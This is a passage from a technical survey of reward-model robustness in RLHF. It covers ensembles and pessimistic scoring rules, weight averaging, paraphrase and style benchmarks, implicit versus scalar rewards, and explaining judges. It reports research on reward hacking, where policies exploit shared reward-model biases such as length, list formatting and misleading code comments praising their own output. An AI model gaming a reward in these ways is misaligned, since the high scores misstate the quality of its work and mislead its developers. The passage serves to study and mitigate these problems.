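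The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose three members score two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Member scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.1 · variance | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, −1 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.20 | −1.00 |
| B | 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
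| Preferred | | A | B | A | B |

The mean ranks A above B because two high scores outweigh the third. The worst case ranks B higher, and the uncertainty-weighted rule can choose either, depending on λ. The right choice depends on whether the third member's low score for A is correct. If A is nonsense and only that member scored it low, caution avoids rewarding a bad answer, but if that member undervalues a good answer, choosing B means rejecting it.

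The cautious rules also need all members' scores to share a common zero, which training on comparisons does not provide. Adding 10 to both of the third member's scores in this example changes A's scores to 5, 5 and 9 and B's to 3, 2 and 11. The third member still scores B higher by the same margin, and A's mean is still 1 point higher, but the worst-case rule and the heavier variance penalty now rank A first as well. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented such shifts by adding to the training loss a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every member's scores towards zero.

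Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

cautious reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)

The formula gives the lowest value an adversary can reach by shifting weight from high-scoring members to low-scoring ones, where the value is the weighted average score plus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, in nats, from equal weights. A very large β keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the mean score. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

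When reward models split into groups that disagree, their scores are not normally distributed, and the variance penalty can be too large. For response A with β = 1, the full formula gives a score of 0.09, whereas the matching variance penalty gives −1. With λ = 1, the penalty gives −5, far below the lowest score from any member. A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% for five members with normally distributed scores. They ran no experiments, so the formula shows what each rule assumes but not which one trains the best policy.

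### How much ensembles helped

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward method with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Most of their ensembles had five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters each, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data with different seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

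In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single proxy reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy labels. The two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. The spread of the members' scores helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, training on the mean multiplied the variance between members by about 2.5, while training with the variance penalty raised it by only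 about 20%. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that some members overrated. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller gains and less difference between rules for combining scores. They compared five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed with ones whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and judged the outputs with a larger T5 reward model. In one test, they used 3-billion-parameter reward models to select the best of 64 Reddit summaries. The selected summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. These ensembles all used the mean score, which was usually the best rule or close to it.

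The results of PPO depended heavily on the size of the members. With the weakest KL penalty they tried on Reddit summaries, the evaluator gave the trained policies these average rewards:

| Reward used in training | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | −1.31 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | −0.82 | 2.04 | 2.37 |

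When the researchers made the penalty ten times stronger, every row with the smallest members improved to about −0.4, so overoptimisation had occurred even with separately pretrained members. At 3 billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble nearly tied on this measure. A prompted PaLM 2 judge, which had not learned from the same preference data as the reward models, detected more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator, which suggests that the T5 evaluator shared some of the reward models' biases.

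Label noise may account for part of the gap between the two sets of results. Randomly flipped labels cause small reward models to make errors that vary from run to run, which a variance penalty can catch. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found the cautious rules slightly ahead of the mean for their smaller models on Reddit summaries. Unlike random flips, their human labels could also contain systematic biases that every ensemble member learned.

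### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory and computation of one to score a response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM* by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single model. They fine-tune the reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the learning rate, dropout, data order and starting checkpoint. This still requires several training runs, but scoring takes no more memory or computation than with one reward model.

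Weight averaging works because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough together that models between them stay accurate. This is surprising, since networks are not linear and the average of two good ones could easily be bad. Models pretrained from different seeds, which made the better ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*, cannot be averaged this way because they lack that shared pretraining.

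Compared with averaging outputs, averaging weights also filters out more of what only some runs learn. Ramé and colleagues show this in a simplified two-layer model, where the first layer extracts features and the second sets how much each one counts towards the score. If a share p of the runs learns a feature, averaging outputs multiplies its effect by p. Averaging weights multiplies each layer's contribution by p, so the feature's effect is multiplied by p². With averaged weights, a feature learned in 90% of runs therefore counts about 20 times as much as one learned in 20%, compared with 4.5 times with averaged outputs.

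Memorised labelling mistakes tend to differ between training runs, so the weight average should retain fewer of them. To test this, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the output average did. It also fitted the clean training labels slightly less well, but did slightly better on summaries written by other policies.

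A policy trained with a weight average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The judge was the same PaLM model that had labelled the training pairs, so the figure measures agreement with that model, not with people. Policy quality, as scored by a separate, larger reward model, rose during training and later collapsed. Averaging more models delayed the collapse. Ten models delayed it longer than six but did not raise the peak. The comparison with ordinary output averaging used only two models to limit compute, so it does not show how weight averaging would perform against a full-sized ensemble.

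Weight averaging does not change a feature that every run learns (p = 1), even a mistaken one such as a preference for length.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found this kind of error in their Reddit summaries. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Policies trained on the individual reward models all wrote much longer summaries, and the policy trained on the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries. It also copied stretches of the original post that were about twice as long.

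Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble learn the same slight preference for longer summaries from the same data, extend it too far, and each add 1 point to a padded summary. The mean and the lowest score both rise by 1, and the variance stays the same. The ensemble therefore rewards the padding in full whether it uses the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a variance penalty.

When the reward was factual consistency, every member of the ensemble drove the policy towards short summaries with few numbers, and ensembling helped little. In conversation, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but lists made up about half of the replies from policies trained on the ensemble and on three of its members. The ensemble in these tests averaged its members' rewards. A more cautious rule might have reduced the lists somewhat, since two members favoured them less, but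 it could have done little about the short summaries, which every member favoured.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the distinction into a formula. Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own, with all the parts independent of one another. For J members,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

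If the shared error c and each member's own error u both have variance 1, a single member's error has variance 2. Averaging five members reduces this to 1.2, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 1. Disagreement among the five is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if c had variance 100.

No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If five reward models all give a response 4 points, the scores are the same whether it deserves 4 or it deserves 1 and all five overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so detecting a shared error requires either outside information, such as human labels or a program that checks answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise. Comparing the scores with those of a stronger judge helps only partly, because the judge's own random errors look like an opposite error shared by all the reward models.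 In one check, two such judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Whether the findings held in 2025 and 2026

Afrin and Shihab's August 2026 experiment gives the most direct recent comparison of the rules, though only for best-of-n. Five judge models scored 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the solutions were checked against exact answers. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also substantially reduced how much the winning score overstated quality. In a separate test, the errors of four judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

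No rule for combining the ensemble's scores clearly beat the plain mean. Selecting by the mean found a correct solution for 12 of the 120 problems, while the lowest score and the uncertainty-weighted rule each found 13. Perfect selection would have found 44. This result is closer to Eisenstein and colleagues' findings than to the large advantage for cautious rules under label noise reported in 2023, but a difference of one problem is too small to be conclusive. The model writing the solutions had only 360 million parameters, far fewer than the systems developers now train, and only about 3% of its attempts were correct. A small experiment with DPO was inconclusive.

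Pessimism can be applied to the reward or to how far the policy may move from its reference. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tests the second kind, using an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward models to supply both the reward and a measure of uncertainty. It reports that keeping the policy closer to its reference during offline training does not guarantee safety when training continues online, and can amplify reward hacking. It does not test whether subtracting the ensemble's variance from the reward would help.

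Other recent work estimates uncertainty without training several full reward models. Ensemble members can share most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a shared model) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a final linear layer. All such members share their pretraining, though, which limits how much their errors can differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to predict a range of plausible rewards. During GRPO, it uses the middle of the range as the reward and treats a wide range as a sign that the reward may be unreliable.

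*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises responses whose internal features are far from those of the starting policy's responses. Unlike a penalty based on disagreement between reward models, this can penalise an unfamiliar response even when every reward model would agree on its score. But it will also penalise a better answer if the starting policy would rarely have written anything like it.

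## Reworded answers and unfamiliar prompts

All members of an ensemble can learn the same mistaken cue, and their scores alone won't reveal it. Rewording the responses can expose the problem without new human labels, because a flipped ranking suggests that the reward model was relying on the wording. Testing on unfamiliar prompts requires someone to judge the new answers, and the best evidence on such prompts comes from a full training run.

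### How far rewording lowers accuracy

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to response pairs from RewardBench. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text or copying the correct response into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Others imitate everyday noise with typos, machine paraphrases, or letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets. The rest target code, mathematics or safety prompts.

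The test checks rankings rather than scores. Adding quotation marks, for example, makes both responses in a pair slightly uglier by the same amount, so their ranking should stay the same.

The researchers tested seven scalar reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative ones with 8 to 70 billion, all ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. For the generative models, they compared the probabilities of the letters A and B, which stood for the two responses, so these results do not cover written explanations. The table gives pairwise accuracy, in per cent, before and after each change for three of the ten models.

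| Change | Skywork-Reward, 8B scalar | Skywork-Reward, 27B scalar | Skywork-Critic, 70B generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 → 92 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
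| Comment "bad" on every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| "Bad" on the correct program, "good" on the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

The paraphrase row matters most for RLHF, since a policy can word the same answer in many ways. These three models lost 10 to 16 points there. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and could have improved a clumsy rejected response or blurred a small difference between the two responses. Wu and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found the paraphrases reasonable, but they do not strictly guarantee that the paraphrases preserve the meaning.

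Misleading comments in the code are a more artificial test, and a correct program labelled "bad" on every line is worse to read. But the 8B and 70B models were unaffected when both programs carried the same comment, so the contrast between "good" and "bad" flipped their rankings. A policy trained on such a reward model could earn a higher score by praising its own code.

The mathematics row reflects a flaw in RewardBench. In all its mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model can therefore pick the correct solution without checking any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the 8B scalar model fell from 95% to 73%. InternLM2, a 20-billion-parameter model, did not fall, so not every reward model depended on the box.

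The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. RewardBench therefore overstates these models' accuracy and may also misrank them.

Counting only flipped rankings also understates the problem for policy training, because many scores changed a lot even when the ranking stayed the same. If two responses in a GRPO group give the same answer in different words and receive different scores, training will reinforce one wording over the other.

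### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. Their data, HelpSteer2, contain human ratings of individual responses, so the model could learn to predict a rating s directly. For each response y they generated a paraphrase ỹ and minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α set to 10. The second term alone would be satisfied by a model that gives everything the same score, and the first term prevents this.

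For comparison, they trained a model that treated each paraphrase as another example with the same human rating, so the second term of the loss becomes (r(x, ỹ) − s)². Suppose the rating is 3.0 and the model scores the original at 3.2 and the paraphrase at 2.6. The first loss is 0.04 + 10 × 0.36 = 3.64, almost all of it from the disagreement between the two scores. The second loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

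In the table, each cell gives the result of standard training followed by the result of training for equal scores.

| RewardBench split | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on transformed pairs | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

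The drop in accuracy roughly halved on both chat splits, but a drop also shrinks when a model starts from a lower accuracy. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, about 4.2 points of the reduction come from lower accuracy on the original pairs and only about 3.6 from higher accuracy on the transformed pairs. On Safety, the new model was less accurate on both kinds of pair. Wu and colleagues give more weight to the transformed pairs because models can overfit to RewardBench. That concern is reasonable for leading public models, but less so for a model trained only on HelpSteer2. The simpler method, which adds paraphrases as extra examples, reduced the drop less on every split.

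More surprisingly, training on paraphrases also helped with other transformations. On the Chat split, the average drop across all of these fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. But on Chat Hard, even the drop under paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

The new reward model also selected somewhat better responses. A Llama judge compared its best-of-64 picks with those of the standard reward model, and compared two policies that the researchers had fine-tuned on such picks. The new model won up to 59% of these comparisons. Among pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, it won 58% and 57% in the two best-of-64 tests and 52% with the fine-tuned policies. These length-matched tests had at most 250 pairs each, so 52% is no clear advantage. The researchers did not train a policy with PPO or GRPO, so it is unknown whether equal scores on paraphrases would delay overoptimisation.

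### When style and correctness conflict

Most of these transformations change both responses in the same way. In the *RM-Bench* test (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the two responses can differ in style as well as correctness, so a reward model can score a wrong answer higher for its style.

GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong response to each prompt, except for harmful requests, where it wrote only the correct one. Many benchmarks instead pair a strong model's response with a weak model's, so a reward model can pick the right response by recognising the strong model's style. For the chat questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors and had people confirm them. They checked code with unit tests and mathematics against known answers.

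Each response has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, and the wrong response does in three "hard" ones. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three types, while one that always scored the more elaborate style higher would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong.

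Skywork-Reward, then among the best public models, reached 46.6% on the hard comparisons, slightly below chance. But the responses being compared can differ greatly in style. In the chat questions, short correct responses average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average 406 and 489. Some people might reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a single correct line, so the test measures attention to correctness rather than overall preference.

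An example from RM-Bench separates the two influences more clearly. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19. On this prompt, a policy trained on this reward model would gain far more reward from adding the clause than from correcting the error.

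### Why implicit reward models depend on particular words

Liu and colleagues also found that DPO-trained models, which supply an implicit reward, did better on RM-Bench than comparable scalar models. Several earlier comparisons had found the reverse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training both kinds from the same starting model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so that they differed only in how they calculated the reward.

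A scalar model computes its score from a hidden vector h, the list of numbers that the network produces after reading the prompt and the whole response. Suppose training leaves the network fixed and adjusts only the final scoring layer. One training step on a pair then changes the score of any other response by

η · g · ⟨h(new), h(preferred) − h(rejected)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ordering, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The wording of the new response matters only through its hidden vector. Paraphrases tend to have similar hidden vectors, so a step that raises one response's score usually raises its paraphrase's score too.

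An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token in the response, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. Making one word more likely therefore makes its synonyms less likely. Suppose that after "In my view, the answer is", the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% and "certainly" 20%. If training raises "yes" to 70% and the other words shrink in proportion, "certainly" falls to 10%. The implicit reward for "yes" rises by β · ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56β, and the reward for "certainly" falls by 0.69β. The opposite happens with a rejected answer such as "My judgement: no", where making "no" less likely makes "nope" more likely. A model that has learned to rank "yes" above "no" can therefore rank "nope" above "certainly".

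A small experiment by Razin and colleagues came close to this. The prompts asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. In the training data, four hand-written responses expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the scalar models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards. This is an extreme case, because the models had only eight fixed responses to learn from.

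The researchers then used ordinary preference data and six starting models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test pairs | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | From the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | From the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
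| | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Scalar models were more accurate than implicit models on reworded chat responses, but rewording lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for implicit models. Scalar models' lead was larger on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this larger lead to the same mechanism, since even ordinary test responses use different words from the training responses. Their explanation is plausible, but it means these three rows don't isolate the effect of rewording.

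In mathematics, scalar models scored 98.8% and implicit ones scored near chance, but the test pairs came from the RewardBench subset in which the answer format reveals the correct solution. The scalar models may have scored so high partly because they recognised the box around the answer.

When models trained on chat were tested on unfamiliar subjects, the order reversed, and the implicit models led by about 10 points. This may help explain the RM-Bench result, since two of RM-Bench's four domains are mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish what caused the reversal.

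The researchers also tested another explanation for the weakness of implicit models. Raising the reward an implicit model gives a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write that answer, so these models might struggle on tasks where writing an answer is harder than checking one. The test used one such task, finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models learned to check routes without learning to write them. They judged proposed routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the scalar models' 98.0%, but never wrote a valid route themselves.

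Generative reward models that score a response by the probability of "Yes", without writing an explanation, behaved like the scalar models in these tests. They also process the whole response before producing a score, so the response's wording affects the score mainly through the hidden vector.

### Unfamiliar prompts in a full training run

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They ran RLHF first, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Later stages covered instruction following, mathematics, code and software repair, with most of the reward coming from programs or reference solutions.

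The team trained their 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model on about 82,000 preference pairs, some of them designed to stop it from relying on polish. For those pairs, they had a stronger language model answer a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and marked its answer as worse than a weaker model's answer to the original prompt.

When the team included RLHF prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attribute to inaccurate or misleading rewards. In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage also lowered performance by 2% on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Both are observations from development, not controlled comparisons, so they are more useful as warnings than as estimates of the likely damage.

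The remedy was to draw RLHF prompts only from the reward model's own preference dataset and to remove those related to mathematics or competitive programming. This largely removes prompt shift but does not address policy shift. Excluding those subjects suited a project that had a more reliable way to reward mathematics and code later. A developer who wanted to improve legal advice could not drop legal prompts and would have to collect comparisons for them.

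Even with the restricted prompts, scores fell after RLHF on IFEval, which tests whether models follow strict instructions such as word limits. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the RLHF prompts and the test prompts, and partly to a reward model that gave more weight to qualities people like than to exact compliance.

### What changed with a larger reward model

There is stronger evidence for the effect of reward model size. Wang and colleagues trained reward models of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

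| Parameters | All of RewardBench | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 | 85.1 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 | 89.0 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 | 89.7 |

They then ran the same RLHF recipe with reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters on a single 7-billion-parameter policy. The main measure was ArenaHard, in which a language-model judge grades answers to difficult user prompts. They reported scores with and without style control, an adjustment that tries to remove the effect of length and formatting.

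The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best style-controlled score. The policy trained with the smallest scored much lower with style control than without it, which suggests that much of its apparent improvement was in style. The training curves support this. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer responses, while with the 72-billion-parameter model, response length stayed much steadier. The policy trained with the largest model also scored about 3% higher on AIME25 than the one trained with the smallest, but code results differed by less than 1%.

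Wang and colleagues also found ways to keep training stable with the 7-billion-parameter reward model. GRPO can average its loss over all tokens in a batch, which gives a 2,000-token response ten times the weight of a 200-token one. It can also average within each response first, so that both responses count equally. Switching to this second method limited the growth in response length. The researchers also passed the normalised rewards through the tanh function, which squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. A response 2.4 standard deviations above its group's mean then gets a reward of 0.98, and one 0.6 above gets 0.54, so the first reward is less than twice as large as the second instead of four times as large.

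| Settings with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Step of best checkpoint before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard with style control | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Average within responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| Average within responses, plus tanh | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The last row shows why stability in this sense is not enough. Training stayed usable for 400 more steps than in the row above, and the plain ArenaHard score was 2.1 points higher, but the style-controlled score was 0.8 points lower and the AIME25 score 2.0 points lower. The extra steps seem to have improved mainly the style of the answers.

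All three runs used the same small KL penalty, so its effect can't be determined from the table, and the claim that it prevents early collapse again rests on the team's observation. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures. The plain ArenaHard score was 91.0 without them and 90.0 with them. Those runs used a different, stronger policy, so their scores can't be compared with those in the table.

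### Whether size removes surface cues or only weakens them

On this evidence, larger reward models rely less on surface cues but still use them. Only NVIDIA's comparison varied size while keeping the model family and training recipe fixed, and its larger reward models clearly relied less on length and format. But style control corrects only for measured features, and stable response length does not rule out reliance on other cues.

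Across public reward models, size is a poor guide to robustness. On RM-Bench, NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model averaged 69.5%, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 70.1%. On reWordBench, typos lowered the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by 17 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 4. The 70-billion-parameter generative model ranked the wrong program first in 58% of pairs when the comments were misleading. These models also differ in training data and initial model, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, but they show that a large reward model can still depend heavily on surface features.

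The training data give a reason to expect this. If annotators chose longer answers more often, length helps predict their choices, and training a larger model to fit those choices more closely does not discourage it from using length. A larger model may judge substance better and so rely less on length, but it can learn that length is misleading only from pairs in which the longer answer lost. NVIDIA's off-topic pairs provide similar examples for polish, in which the more polished answer lost, and the paraphrase penalty in reWordBench directly targets sensitivity to wording.

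A policy may also exploit a weak cue more heavily as training continues. The RLHF stage for NVIDIA's final models lasted about 800 steps, so the results don't show how much a policy would exploit such cues in a longer run against the same 72-billion-parameter reward model.

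## The first reward models that explain before they score

A scalar reward model of any size takes a response and returns a number without writing out any reasoning. Several research groups have instead trained language models to write their reasons before giving a verdict.

### Why an explanation might help

A language model learns a lot about facts, code and argument during pretraining, and it learns to express that knowledge by writing. A scalar reward model replaces the original output layer with one trained on a comparatively small set of preference pairs. If keeping the original layer helps a model use its pretrained knowledge, a generative reward model should beat a scalar one built from the same language model and pairs, mostly on subjects the pairs don't cover. But a judge that writes only "A" or "B" also keeps the original layer, so this advantage may not require an explanation.

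Writing an explanation also gives the judge more computation. Each token takes another pass through the network, and later passes can build on what the judge has already written. For example, a judge can solve an equation and then compare its result with the one in the response. If the extra computation helps, longer explanations should raise accuracy most on problems that take several steps to check.

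A judge that samples its explanations can also judge the same pair several times and return the majority verdict. Voting reduces random variation, but it makes the judge more consistently wrong on pairs it usually misjudges. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time on each of three pairs and 40% of the time on a fourth. A single verdict is right 62.5% of the time on average, but the majority of a very large number of verdicts would be right on three of the four pairs, or 75%. With two pairs of each kind, voting would lower accuracy from 55% to 50%. Comparing the accuracy of single and majority verdicts on the same pairs measures the net effect.

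People can read a reward model's explanation and look for mistakes, but this helps only if the stated reasons produced the verdict. Accuracy does not show that they did, because the model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A better test would be to change the stated reasons and check whether the verdict changes too.

### Training a judge on its own explanations

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge could learn to explain its verdicts without anyone writing explanations for it. They built all their reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. The generative ones read a prompt and two responses together.

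The version without explanations reports the probability of "A" as the next token, which serves as the probability p that the first response is better. The version with explanations samples its reasons and then a verdict, so p comes from the share of samples that favour the first response. PPO needs a score for each response, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies one if every response is compared with the same reference response:

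r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) = log [p / (1 − p)]

If 24 of 32 explanations favour the response, p is 0.75 and the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. If all 32 favour it, the formula gives infinity, so a developer would have to cap the score. Mahan and colleagues described this conversion but did not train a policy with it.

To train the explanations, the researchers adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning. The judge first samples an explanation and a verdict for each pair in a third of the dataset. The simpler version, STaR-SFT, fine-tunes the judge on the samples whose verdict matches the label. STaR-DPO also uses the failures. It contrasts an explanation that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict, and uses DPO to make the first more likely relative to the second. The updated judge then repeats the process on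 the next third of the data.

The filter checks only the verdict. With two options, a judge that guessed would pass half the time, whatever reasons it gave.

Even without training, asking for an explanation raised the Llama model's accuracy from 52.3% to 67.8% on UltraFeedback and from 60.6% to 75.2% on RewardBench. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on UltraFeedback. The explaining judges had completed three rounds.

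| Judge | UltraFeedback, one vote | UltraFeedback, 32 votes | RewardBench, one vote | RewardBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73–74 | – | 78.9 | – |
| STaR-SFT | 66.1 | 67.4 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| STaR-DPO | 72.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Explanations written to fit the known label | 71.2 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

The Bradley–Terry model also reached 73% to 74% on UltraFeedback, but it scored lower on RewardBench than the judge without explanations. The best explaining judge therefore matched the Bradley–Terry model on familiar data and beat it on unfamiliar data, as Mahan and colleagues had hoped.

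The explanation itself looks less important in light of the single-vote results. With one vote, STaR-DPO scored between 78.3% and 79.2% on RewardBench over its three rounds, while the judge without explanations scored 78.9%. After training on general chat, nearly all of the overall advantage came from taking 32 votes. Explanations made those votes possible, since a judge that reads a token probability gives the same answer every time. But a developer who generates only one explanation per comparison would gain almost nothing on average. Explanations may still help in particular areas. On safety prompts, STaR-DPO reached 91.0% with 32 votes, compared with 81.8% for the best model that did not explain.

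The explanation mattered more when the training data required reasoning. Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out UltraInteract pairs, the models without explanations scored about 94% and STaR-DPO 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, the untrained explaining judge 76.6% and the trained judge without explanations 70.8%. Voting raised STaR-DPO's overall RewardBench score by only about 5 points, so it probably accounts for just part of the 16-point lead over the trained judge without explanations.

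The Bradley–Terry model fell below 50% on those reasoning questions. A score below chance suggests that it had learned a cue that favoured wrong answers on the new questions. That cue could have been answer format, since Wu and colleagues found that RewardBench's correct and incorrect mathematics solutions differ consistently in format.

Judges trained on explanations written by a model that already knew the label did well on pairs like those in their training data and badly on others. With UltraInteract, accuracy after three rounds was 90.8% on the dataset's own pairs and 58.2% on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between these explanations and the ones the judge would write itself.

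Their tests with explanations from other models support this only in part. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's explanations scored 70.5% on RewardBench. Another judge began with GPT-4's explanations, switched to its own for two more rounds, and improved from 69.6% to 78.3%. But when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the first round of explanations, the judge's score fell from 77.1% to 63.4% after the same switch.

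### Generative scoring without the explanation

A comparison in Wang, Gan and colleagues' *GRAM* (2025) better isolates the effect of generative scoring, because none of its trained models write explanations. The researchers trained a scalar model and a generative judge from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 400,000 preference pairs. They also trained GRAM, a generative judge with an extra stage of pretraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent. HHH-Alignment tests for helpful, honest and harmless responses.

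| Reward model | Same dataset | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Generative, verdict only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

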